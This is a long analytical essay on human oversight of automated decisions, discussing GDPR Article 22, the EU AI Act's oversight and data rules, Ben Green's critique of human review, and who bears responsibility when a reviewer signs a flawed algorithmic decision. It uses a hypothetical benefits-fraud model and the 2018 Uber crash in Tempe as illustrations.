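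Countries outside the EU have passed both stricter and looser versions. Kenya and South Africa prohibit solely automated decisions by default, while Brazil and Uganda allow them but protect the people they affect. The protection is often a right to have a person reconsider the decision afterwards, which 12 of the laws in Green's survey explicitly include. Green objects that this right helps people only after they have been harmed, and only if they know about it and can use it. It would not help the 126 honest seasonal workers who never appealed when the benefits agency stopped their payments.

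The word "solely" also limits these laws. Green points out that in high-stakes cases a public official usually makes the final decision already, so the restriction doesn't apply to many of the systems that worry people most. The restriction may also encourage an organisation to add a person who approves everything.

Regulators have tried to close this loophole through guidance. In 2018 the Article 29 Working Party, a group of European data protection authorities, advised that human involvement must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The UK's Information Commissioner's Office likewise advised in 2020 that Article 22 still applies to a decision that someone has merely "rubber-stamped". That advice predates the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, so it reflects how the regulator read the earlier law. On this reading, Article 22 still applies when a caseworker selects 400 claims and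 approves the stops together.

Both bodies also warn that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. This is the closest the guidance comes to requiring a result, but it is a poor test, because frequent agreement may only mean that the model is accurate. An agency could also pass the test by telling caseworkers to reverse a few more outputs, whether or not they were wrong.

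The EU's Court of Justice dealt with another way around Article 22 in SCHUFA, a case about a German credit-scoring company. It ruled that a score can itself be the decision. Suppose a supplier calculates a fraud score for each claim, and the agency's caseworkers stop payments almost every time the score is above 90. The agency could argue that its caseworkers make the decisions, and the supplier could argue that it only does the calculations. But if the score is the decision, the caseworkers get involved too late to take it outside Article 22. The argument that the score is the decision would be weaker if the caseworkers often reached a different conclusion after reading the file.

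### Insistence on human discretion

Other rules require a person to have the final say. For federal decisions likely to have a high impact, Canada's directive on automated decisions, in the 2021 version that Green quotes, requires "specific human intervention points" in the process and a human to make the final decision. This would rule out an arrangement in which the agency stops payments at five o'clock if no caseworker has objected.

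Most of Green's examples come from American courts and child-welfare agencies that use risk scores. Northpointe, which developed the COMPAS score for criminal defendants, advises staff to override the score when their professional judgment differs. Allegheny County's human services department wrote that its screening tool should have few if any unintended adverse effects, because workers were willing to use their own discretion. But its screeners investigated most of the reports that the tool had wrongly labelled "mandatory".

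The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on judges' discretion in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when sentencing, as long as each score came with a list of concerns about the tool and did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court "would have imposed the same sentence" without the score.

Green considers this reasoning contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. The contradiction isn't complete, since a judge could let a score tip the balance only in close cases. But an appeal court would struggle to tell whether a judge did this, because it has to work out what sentence the judge would have given without the score. Even the judge may not know, since people often give a score more weight than they realise.

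### Demands for "meaningful" input

A Washington State law of 2020 allows state and local agencies to use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review". Green found no precise definition of "meaningful" in the seven documents in this group, but he identified three common elements:

- The reviewer has the competence and authority to disagree with the system.
- She understands how the system works and what its output means.
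- She considers all the relevant information and does not depend on the output.

He doubts that these elements would make review effective. Besides the evidence on judges' overrides and on explanations, he notes that training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Some of the elements may still be necessary for good review without guaranteeing it.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act is more detailed. Its rules on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in employment, education, policing and essential services, so the rules would probably cover the agency's software. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which supplies a system, and the deployer, which uses it.

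The provider's part is in Article 14. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

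- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Article 14 of the AI Act generally doesn't require anyone to approve each output, so a human on the loop might be enough. An agency could therefore comply with the AI Act but still have a problem under the GDPR. If payments stop automatically at five o'clock unless a caseworker intervenes, she can override the system, but decisions on claims that nobody opens are probably still "solely" automated.

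The deployer's main duty, set out in Article 26, is to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, but it may organise its own staff and resources as it sees fit. If the supplier's instructions recommend ten minutes for each flagged claim, the agency has to take that recommendation seriously. If the instructions don't recommend a time, the agency must decide for itself how many caseworkers it needs to provide "necessary support".

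Article 26 also requires the deployer to monitor the system. If the agency has reason to think that following the instructions could create certain serious risks, it must inform the provider and the regulator without undue delay and suspend the system. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them. It must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Public authorities must register their use.

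Organisations can easily mistake paperwork for compliance. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned oversight. A chart can show who holds the role, but not whether that person has the training or time for it.

McClune (2026) complains in *AI's human in the loop means you* that nobody says exactly how companies should fulfil the oversight duty or how anyone will enforce it. The Act does require member states to set penalties for infringements and provides for Commission guidelines on Articles 14 and 26. But neither article specifies a caseload, a minimum time per case or a test reviewers must pass.

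### The two-person rule for biometric identification

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. It puts at least two people in the loop, because a deployer may not act on a match until they have each verified and confirmed it separately. Each must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on how independent the two reviewers' judgments are. Suppose a system produces 100 wrong matches, and each reviewer alone would accept 40 of them. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both accept only 16. If the second reviewer always followed the first, 40 would still get through. The requirement to review "separately" should prevent such copying, but the same blurred photograph could still mislead both reviewers.

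The second check also increases the share of correct matches that are rejected. If each reviewer rejects 10% of correct matches and the reviewers' mistakes are again unrelated, the pair will reject 19%. That may be acceptable when a wrong match could lead to an arrest.

The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong identification can do great harm in these areas.

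Under Article 26, police who use biometric identification on recorded material, such as stored video, may not rely solely on the system's output to take a decision that adversely affects a person's legal position. For a targeted search for a suspected or convicted person, they also need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, either in advance or within 48 hours. They do not need this authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts linked to the offence.

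The word "solely" raises the same difficulty here as in the GDPR. If an officer looks at a match, finds it convincing and makes an arrest without other evidence, a court would have to decide whether the arrest was based solely on the output. The answer matters because a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest, as it did in Detroit.

### When the AI Act's duties apply

In late 2026 the duties in Articles 10, 14 and 26 are not yet binding. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national supervision were not ready. The new dates are:

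- 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists as high-risk because of their use, such as those in employment or essential services
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems covered by EU product-safety law, such as AI in medical devices.

A National Law Review article gives 2 August 2026 as the previous date for the first group. It warns organisations not to treat the amendment as a broad pause in regulation.

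The amendment also relaxed a general duty on staff training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now only have to take measures to support that knowledge. The more specific duty to assign competent and trained people to oversight keeps the same wording in the consolidated text of July 2026, which is reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

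If an organisation puts a high-risk system into service before the relevant date, the duties generally apply only if someone significantly changes its design afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the agency installs its fraud software in March 2027 and leaves it unchanged, it may have until August 2030 to meet the oversight requirements. A private bank that does the same with a credit-scoring system has no such deadline.

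This gives private companies a reason to install systems early and avoid redesigning them. The transitional rule refers to significant changes in a system's design but doesn't specify whether retraining counts as one. The agency may retrain its semi-supervised model every year on new claims and pseudo-labels. If retraining doesn't count, the model's behaviour could change a great deal before the oversight duties apply.

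### What each rule requires of the reviewer

The European rules differ in how much they demand of the person who reviews a case.

| | Authority | Competence | Information | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | None |
| Guidance on Article 22 | Power to override | Required | All information relevant to the case | Not specified | Near-constant agreement is suspect |
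| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Power to override the output and stop the system | Competence and training | The system's limits and how to interpret its output | Not specified, but may be part of "support" | No detection rate |
| AI Act, two-person rule | Required for both people | Competence and training for both | As above | Not specified | Two separate confirmations |

The AI Act and the guidance on Article 22 require different kinds of information. Under the guidance, a reviewer should weigh the system's recommendation against the other facts of the case. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act mainly concern her understanding of the system. A caseworker is most likely to correct the error if she knows that the model performs badly on seasonal workers and also has the letter from the farm, but she might have only one of these.

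None of these rules sets a minimum detection rate. The AI Act's closest equivalent is its requirement that people can "effectively" oversee a system, to prevent or minimise risk. A regulator could reasonably conclude that reviewers who miss 86% of dangerous outputs do not meet that requirement.

There are good reasons not to write a single detection rate into a general law. A rate that is acceptable for spam would be far too low for cancer, so the AI Act requires oversight proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and its context. Reviewers could also reach almost any detection rate by rejecting nearly everything. But a law could require each deployer to set and publish its own targets for detection and false corrections.

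### Where training labels fall

The caseworkers' labelling of 1,000 past claims does not fulfil any of these review duties. The AI Act covers that work in Article 10, on data governance. The European Commission's *Article 10* page lists "annotation" and "labelling" among the data preparation steps that need appropriate management. Article 14 covers oversight while a system is in use. A supplier therefore can't satisfy Article 14 by showing that experts labelled its training data, even if they labelled every case correctly.

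Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete. It does not require human labels. In the agency's case, the training data would include any of the 99,000 uninvestigated claims that the model learned from. The 2,800 wrong pseudo-labels are errors in that data, but Article 10 sets no maximum error rate, just as Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate.

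For some claimants, the rules on data may matter more than the rules on review. The agency never refers honest seasonal workers' claims to a caseworker, so giving caseworkers better training or more authority wouldn't help those claimants. But Article 10 requires the data to have suitable statistical properties for the groups the system is meant to be used on, and it requires providers to look for possible biases and gaps in the data. A provider that took these requirements seriously might notice that none of the 1,000 labelled claims came from an honest seasonal worker.

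Article 10 emphasizes bias where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. This would apply if the agency trained a new model on claims that the old model had decided. Accepting an output is part of a caseworker's oversight, but if the agency later uses her answer as a label, it also becomes a matter of data governance.

Before the Digital Omnibus, the Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process especially sensitive personal data, in exceptional cases and with strict safeguards, to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems. The agency could therefore have a legal basis for using such data to check whether its software and caseworkers together treat an ethnic group unfairly, if it can't find out by other means.

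### Green's case against oversight rules

Green mainly objects that rules requiring human oversight legitimise systems that governments should not use. If people can't reliably correct a faulty system, a rule that permits the system as long as people oversee it gives the public a false sense of security. He adds that such rules can shift responsibility from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

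He describes how organisations can encourage trust in an algorithm by claiming it is precise, then answer concerns about its errors by promising human review. Austria's public employment service, for example, used an algorithm to inform decisions about what help to offer jobseekers. It promoted the algorithm as objective and precise, but when people raised concerns, it described the output as only a "second opinion" that staff would review.

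Green also argues that a need for frequent overrides is a reason to question the system itself. If officials don't trust an algorithm without many human corrections, or if it leaves out something essential to the decision, they should improve it or stop using it. This is persuasive where a fault is known and common. The agency should fix how the model treats seasonal workers, not expect caseworkers to correct each case. The argument is less persuasive for rare and unforeseen errors, which every system will make and nobody can remove in advance.

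He calls it an open empirical question whether better training and design could solve the problem, but gives three reasons for doubt. First, organisations usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then expect the same staff to judge its predictions. Second, oversight rules pursue conflicting aims, since governments want algorithms for their consistency and people for their flexibility. Third, even correcting every error would not justify a system whose purpose is unjust. A police force that identified every face correctly could still use facial recognition for oppressive surveillance, and effective reviewers would make it harder to argue for a ban.

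Under a review duty, a caseworker can correct a wrong answer about one claimant, but she can't decide whether the agency should score claimants for fraud at all.

### Justification and approval before adoption

Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. Before an agency could use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, it would have to justify that use in writing and then obtain public approval.

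The written justification would begin with whether the use is acceptable at all. Green supports outright bans on some uses, such as police facial recognition. For other uses, the agency would consider how far the decision requires human discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is. He combines the two considerations as follows:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
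| Less trustworthy algorithm | People mainly or solely decide, with an algorithm only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit | People alone decide |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm mainly or solely decides | People mainly or solely decide, with an algorithm only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit |

He calls an algorithm "trustworthy" if rigorous tests have shown it to be accurate and fair for the task, the outcome it predicts is measurable, and outsiders can examine its code, training data and development. Higher stakes require stronger evidence. The agency would struggle to meet this standard with its current records, because it learns the truth mainly about the claims it investigates.

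The scheme also separates decisions that an agency might otherwise treat as one. Sorting letters by language needs little discretion, so a well-tested model could do it alone. Deciding whether to stop a family's payments during an investigation involves hardship as well as the probability of fraud. Under Green's scheme, people should make that decision, and the agency should give them a model's score only if research shows that the score helps.

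If the agency wants people and an algorithm to work together, it must also produce evidence that the combination works. Green suggests experiments first with members of the public, then with the professionals who will use the system. The agency would then need a plan for monitoring them after adoption. He places the burden of proof on the agency, so human oversight is assumed not to work until evidence shows that it does.

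The justification would then go to the public or to an elected body. Green's local model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use. The city council discusses the report at a public meeting and approves or rejects the proposal. For state and federal agencies, he suggests a version of the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and explains how its final rule takes account of them.

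The AI Act includes parts of this approach. It prohibits some uses of AI, regulates the quality of data and requires public authorities to register high-risk systems. But Articles 14 and 26 do not require deployers to test their reviewers before using a system or to seek public approval. Green criticised the policies he surveyed for omitting the same two steps.

Green's proposal also has weaknesses. Voters or councillors might approve a system that harms an unpopular group, such as people suspected of benefit fraud. The supplier might also update the software every few months after the council has approved it. Green acknowledges that robust public participation remains an open challenge. Still, the procedure would make an agency present its evidence before it buys the software and reorganises its staff, while it can still decide against the system.

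### The case for individual review

Green judges human review mainly as quality control and finds that it performs badly. The best reply is that a claimant may be entitled to have someone consider her own circumstances, even if this does not make decisions more accurate on average. Green cites a 2020 paper by Reuben Binns for the view that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision involves ethical and contextual analysis.

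Suppose the city council has approved the agency's software after excellent tests, and the software then flags a claimant who had several employers in one year because she could accept only short contracts while caring for her dying father. The council could not have considered her case in advance, and the model has no field for her explanation, so someone has to be able to hear it and change the decision. If the law required only prior approval, the agency could reply that it had used an approved system correctly.

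A legal duty of individual review also gives her something to enforce. If the agency must provide meaningful review, she can ask who reviewed her claim and what that person read, and she can challenge an approval that took three seconds. This helps her even if most of the agency's reviewers are careless, but only if she knows about the duty and can afford to enforce it.

Green agrees that some decisions need human discretion, and his scheme would leave people to make them, sometimes without any algorithm. He also opposes letting algorithms decide without human oversight. He disagrees with defenders of individual review mostly about whether the promise of a reviewer should be enough to permit a system. A defender can accept that it should not be enough, and require the agency both to justify the system publicly before adopting it and to review individual cases afterwards.

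The disagreement is harder to settle when the system is accurate. Suppose tests show that the agency's model alone makes 300 errors in 10,000 claims, and that caseworkers who review every output raise the total to 350. If the purpose of review is to prevent errors, the agency should stop reviewing every claim. A defender of individual justice might accept 50 more errors so that a person considers each claimant's circumstances, but she would have to justify this to the 50 people wrongly decided against or in error as a result. A right to review on request might be a compromise because it would focus caseworkers' time on claimants who have something to explain. But it would depend on claimants coming forward, and most of the seasonal workers who filed claims with the agency did not.

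## Who answers for a decision a person has signed

Suppose the agency decides that no payment may stop without a caseworker's signature. The software marks an honest seasonal worker's claim as fraudulent with a confidence of 0.97. A caseworker sees the score and a summary of the claim, spends two minutes on them and signs. If the claimant appeals and wins, the agency can name the caseworker who made the decision. Whether that caseworker is responsible for the mistake depends on what "responsible" means.

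### Four kinds of responsibility

Douer and Meyer draw on philosophy and law to separate four kinds:

- Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position, such as deciding whether to stop a payment.
- Causal responsibility is a person's actual contribution to the outcome.
- Legal responsibility, or liability, is exposure to legal consequences such as damages or punishment.
- Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves praise or blame.

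The signature shows only that the caseworker had the task of deciding this claim and performed it, at least formally. It doesn't show that she influenced the outcome, since a reviewer who signs whatever the model proposes scores zero on the entropy measure. Her liability depends on the law, which may hold her employer liable instead. Whether she deserves blame depends on what she knew and what she could have done.

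*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes a control-room operator who works with an automated alert that is much more reliable than she is. Given the costs of each kind of mistake, a rational operator should always follow the alert, so she has the role of decision-maker but zero causal responsibility. If the alert is wrong one day, her employer might punish her for trusting it, even though she was right to do so. The caseworker could contribute more, but only if she had time to look for information that the model lacks.

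### The argument for a named reviewer

The case for using a reviewer to anchor accountability has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The reviewer had the authority to refuse.
2. She knew enough to judge the claim.
3. She could have acted otherwise.
4. Therefore others may hold her to answer for the decision.

If the caseworker must justify her rejections but not her approvals, she is less free to refuse than she appears to be. She appears to meet the first premise because her screen has a "reject" button.

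The second premise is weaker. She knows that the model's confidence is 0.97 and that the claimant had several employers in one year, but not that the agency chose its 1,000 labelled claims from tip-offs, or that none of them came from an honest seasonal worker. Without that information, she would take a high score as good evidence of fraud. Reading the summary more carefully wouldn't help, because it doesn't show this gap in the labels.

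The third premise is true of any single claim, but not of all her claims together. At two minutes each, she can decide 210 claims in a seven-hour day. If calling an employer and reading the reply takes 20 minutes, she could do this for 21 claims, leaving the other 189 undecided. She could have called this claimant's farm, but she had no particular reason to choose this claim over the others. The agency set this limit when it decided how many caseworkers to hire.

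The conclusion makes two demands, because accountability means both explaining a decision and bearing its consequences. It is fair to expect the caseworker to explain what she did. An honest answer, "I had a score and two minutes", would be useful because it directs attention to whoever arranged the work that way. But the premises don't justify making her bear the consequences of a mistake she had no realistic way to detect.

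### Why expecting to answer still matters

The argument's strength is that people take more care when they expect to answer for what they do. Rahwan counts this among the reasons for having a human in the loop, and finds it hard to think of an alternative until people can punish algorithms. A caseworker who knows that the agency may ask her about any decision has a reason to open the file, and research on automation suggests that people who expect such questions rely less on the machine.

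An incentive can improve only what the person facing it controls. Suppose five more caseworkers would prevent 100 wrongful stops a year, but only the agency's managers can hire them. If the agency disciplines caseworkers for wrongful stops and managers face no consequences, the managers have little reason to spend the money, and the caseworkers can't prevent most of the mistakes however worried they are. The caseworkers might protect themselves by rejecting almost every proposed stop, which would let fraud continue.

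The person held accountable doesn't have to be the one who signs. Accountability is most useful as an incentive when it falls on someone who can change the system, such as the agency's director.

### Responsibility gaps

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn. If nobody can predict or fully control what such a machine will do, it may seem that nobody meets the usual conditions for blame. The seasonal worker's case at first seems to have such a gap. The people who labelled the 1,000 claims did so correctly, and the developer used a standard training method. The caseworker had no sign that the model was wrong, and the director never saw the claim.

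Later philosophers divided the gap into several types. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarises four from Santoni de Sio and Mecacci. In a culpability gap, nobody is to blame. In gaps of moral and public accountability, nobody can explain to the people involved, or to the public, why something happened. In an active responsibility gap, nobody can prevent the harm. A signature alone doesn't close any of these gaps. At the agency, the caseworker can't explain the model's output, and she can't prevent the same error on the next 139 claims from seasonal workers if she doesn't recognise it.

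The agency's gap isn't inevitable, though. A learning system's exact errors may be unpredictable, but people decided to take the labelled claims from tip-offs and to use the model without checking which groups those claims left out. Both decisions carried foreseeable risks. Often the gap exists because an organisation never made anyone responsible for managing such a risk.

### The moral crumple zone

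An organisation can also give responsibility to the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies automation, calls this the "moral crumple zone". The nearest human operator absorbs the blame when a larger system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision. Unlike the car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside, this arrangement protects the system and the organisation behind it.

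*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) notes that this operator is often not the most culpable person but may be the easiest to sue. It suggests asking whether the role was fair, because an organisation may expect too much of an operator or give her conflicting duties. The caseworker is required to clear 210 claims a day and look carefully at each one, and she cannot do both.

In Elish's example from aviation, an autopilot has not malfunctioned in any way that its certification recognises, so the only malfunction left to find is the pilot's. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which quotes her, describes the same pattern in a hospital where a chatbot recommends a harmful combination of medicines and people blame the nurse who failed to catch it. The agency could reason this way about the seasonal worker. If the supplier promised that at least 95% of outputs would be correct, a model that is right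 96% of the time has met its specification even if it is wrong about every honest seasonal worker, and only the caseworker appears to have failed.

The blame may also harm the operator. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on military teams, describes the moral injury of being blamed for an incident that had wider causes. Some operators understand what is happening but feel unable to change it, while others lack the information to understand it.

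### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the operator, the software and the company did.

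Uber required the operator to watch the road and the system, keep her hands above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, take control in an emergency, and record unusual events on a tablet. She was on the loop, since the car kept driving unless she intervened.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
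| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Begins to steer |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried about sudden braking after false alarms. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely, not if it could only make the collision less severe. The design relied on the operator to handle such emergencies.

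She was not watching the road. She looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Her account streamed a television show throughout the trip, according to records. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers said instead that she was looking at a work messaging program, and that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat. If so, she was still looking away from the road, but for work.

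### What investigators found about Uber

The NTSB also found that the company had removed or neglected several other protections:

- In autumn 2017 Uber replaced its two-person crews with single operators, which let it run more test cars. The second person had recorded events and could also watch the road.
- It switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving, because of technical conflicts with its software. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, these systems avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.
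- It had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, so it knew about the problem.
- It had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

The investigators saw the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully as they come to trust it. She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. The investigators wrote that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, especially when failures are rare. An employer that relies on a lone monitor should therefore expect lapses in attention.

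The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) quotes the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, calling the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber. The board doesn't assign legal fault, so its finding of probable cause doesn't determine who deserves punishment.

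### Who was prosecuted

Only the operator faced criminal charges. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had earlier declined to charge Uber as a corporation.

At the sentencing, the prosecutor told the judge that the defendant had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Uber had given her several, including recording events on a tablet, which had been a second employee's job. But she did not use the tablet in the 19 minutes before the crash, so that task did not distract her then. Her lawyer argued that after Uber put her in the car alone, a collision was bound to happen eventually.

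The premises of the accountability argument hold much better for Vasquez than for the caseworker. She could take control at once by braking or steering, she had at least three weeks of training that covered the phone ban, and she would have had time to react if she had been watching. So it is reasonable to hold her responsible for looking away, but this doesn't reduce Uber's responsibility for the design, the staffing or the missing supervision. *What's my role?* (2024) assigns moral responsibility to her for inadequate monitoring and to Uber's testing division for its inadequate safety culture.

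*Unsafe at any AUC* treats the case as a moral crumple zone whether or not the operator's actions could have prevented the death. This persuasively describes the criminal case, in which one person carried all the liability for a failure with many causes. It would be misleading if it suggested that the operator had no choice. An attentive operator might have saved Herzberg, and so might Volvo's brakes, which were entirely under Uber's control.

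### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have tried to say what control would have to be like for responsibility to be fair. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013, in a debate about autonomous weapons. In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it:

- Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant facts and to human reasons for or against an action.
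- Tracing requires a connection between the outcome and at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for it.

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the conditions to the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who argued that a person is morally responsible for an action if it comes from a process that is the person's own and can recognise and respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this idea from a single mind to a system of people and machines.

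Uber's car failed at tracking. A person in the road is about the strongest reason to brake, but the software responded to her changing classification instead. At the agency, a letter from the farm is a strong reason to keep paying the seasonal worker, yet the model would give the same output with or without it. A caseworker could restore tracking if she had time to read the letter and could act on it. Her signature alone adds nothing to tracking, and it adds little to tracing because she doesn't understand how the model treats seasonal work.

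Neither condition requires a person to approve every decision. A system could meet both if it responded to the right reasons and its designers and managers understood it and accepted responsibility. The conditions are less helpful when people's reasons conflict. If the agency's main aim is to cut spending, software that stops doubtful claims cheaply may track the agency's reasons closely but the claimant's hardly at all. Liu and Xu also acknowledge that "meaningful human control" has no universally accepted definition, which makes it hard to use as a legal test.

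### Which job the person is there to do

The 2023 law article *Humans in the Loop*, by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, analyses the different jobs a person may have in a loop. *Don't blame me* cites it for two of these jobs, ensuring responsibility and preserving human judgment in decisions that affect people's lives. Distinguishing the jobs is useful because a person may be good at one and unable to do another.

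The agency might employ a caseworker to catch the model's errors, listen to the claimant, explain the decision or answer for it. She needs information the model lacks to catch errors, time with the claimant to listen, some understanding of the score to explain the decision, and enough control over the decision to be fairly blamed for it. If the agency hires her to listen to claimants and then disciplines her for a statistical error she couldn't see, it is judging her on a job it didn't equip her to do.

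An organisation that never specifies what the human in the loop does can claim credit for every job that person might be doing. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare this to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. They define humanwashing as using the language of human involvement to present a system in the best possible light without disclosing its possible downsides.

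They also object to the word "loop", because a decision about a loan or a benefit usually has no return path like the one between a controller and a machine. Training can involve a real loop, in which people's corrections improve the model, but its purpose is learning and not oversight. They therefore suggest asking whether the human takes part in training or in decisions and, if in decisions, what effect the person has and what evidence supports the claim. If the person has no evident effect, they regard the arrangement as probable humanwashing.

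The test easily rules out training labels as proof of oversight. It is less conclusive about decisions, because a reviewer may have an effect that nobody has measured. In that case, the agency's claim would be unsupported but not necessarily false.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues also point out that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a legal reason to describe their systems as involving a human. They go too far when they suggest that the GDPR's right of access applies only to solely automated decisions. People can ask for the personal data that an organisation holds about them even if a person made the decision.

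### How decision support changes the sense of responsibility

Software can change how responsible a reviewer feels. In the *Don't blame me* experiment, 274 people oversaw a delivery drone through ten critical situations. The screen always showed six actions, but a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the group. Participants could also reject all the actions. The AI left the correct action available in the first nine situations, and in the last one every action led to a crash.

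Participants with only one available action felt less morally responsible than the others. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. Restricting the choice improved accuracy only when a single action remained, so the people who made the best decisions also felt the least responsible for them. Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions, which suggests that they did not regard refusal as a real choice.

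The evidence on how participants judged the AI and the developer is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, judgments about the AI's responsibility did not change, but the results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions. Judgments about the developer did not differ significantly. In addition, the participants were online volunteers in a simulation.

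If two options are enough to make someone feel responsible, an organisation could offer a second option that no sensible person would choose. *Don't blame me* warns designers against such pseudo-choices. The agency's screen might offer "stop payment" and "certify that this claim is free of fraud". A caseworker can't honestly certify that after two minutes, so she would stop the payment and perhaps feel that she had chosen to.

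Observers may blame people who had even less control, so public blame is a poor guide to who controlled an outcome. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) summarises studies of automated driving. In one, people attributed less responsibility to humans as automation increased, partly because they thought the humans had less control. But in another, people still held the occupants of fully automated vehicles responsible, partly because they expected the occupants to foresee possible harm.

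### Dividing the duties

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* describes distributed responsibility, in which several parties share responsibility across a system's life in a way that others can trace and act on. Suppose an outside firm had supplied the agency's 1,000 labels. A reasonable division of responsibility would follow what each party controls.

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
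|---|---|---|
| Label supplier | The human labels and the instructions to labellers | Careless labels, and failure to record doubtful cases or suggestions that labellers saw |
| Developer | Pseudo-labels, training, testing and the screen | Errors that training spreads, and failure to disclose known gaps |
| Agency | The choice of claims to label, the use of the model, staffing and referral rules | Unrepresentative cases, lack of time for review, and the final decision |
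| Reviewer | Her attention and judgment on each claim | Ignoring evidence that she had time to consider, or not reporting that she lacked time |

Dividing responsibility matters more in semi-supervised learning because most of the labels don't come from people. The label supplier can answer for its 1,000 labels but not for the 70,000 pseudo-labels that the developer's software generated from them. In the seasonal worker's case, the supplier made no mistake, but the agency chose unrepresentative claims and the developer's training spread the resulting error. The caseworker, who was the only person to sign the decision, contributed least.

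When responsibility is shared, each party can refer a complaint to the next. The agency should therefore answer to the claimant for the whole decision and then settle with its suppliers. It chose them and has contracts with them, while the claimant may not know they exist. The same rule would protect the caseworker, who should explain her part to the agency but shouldn't have to defend the model.

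### What the affected person can demand

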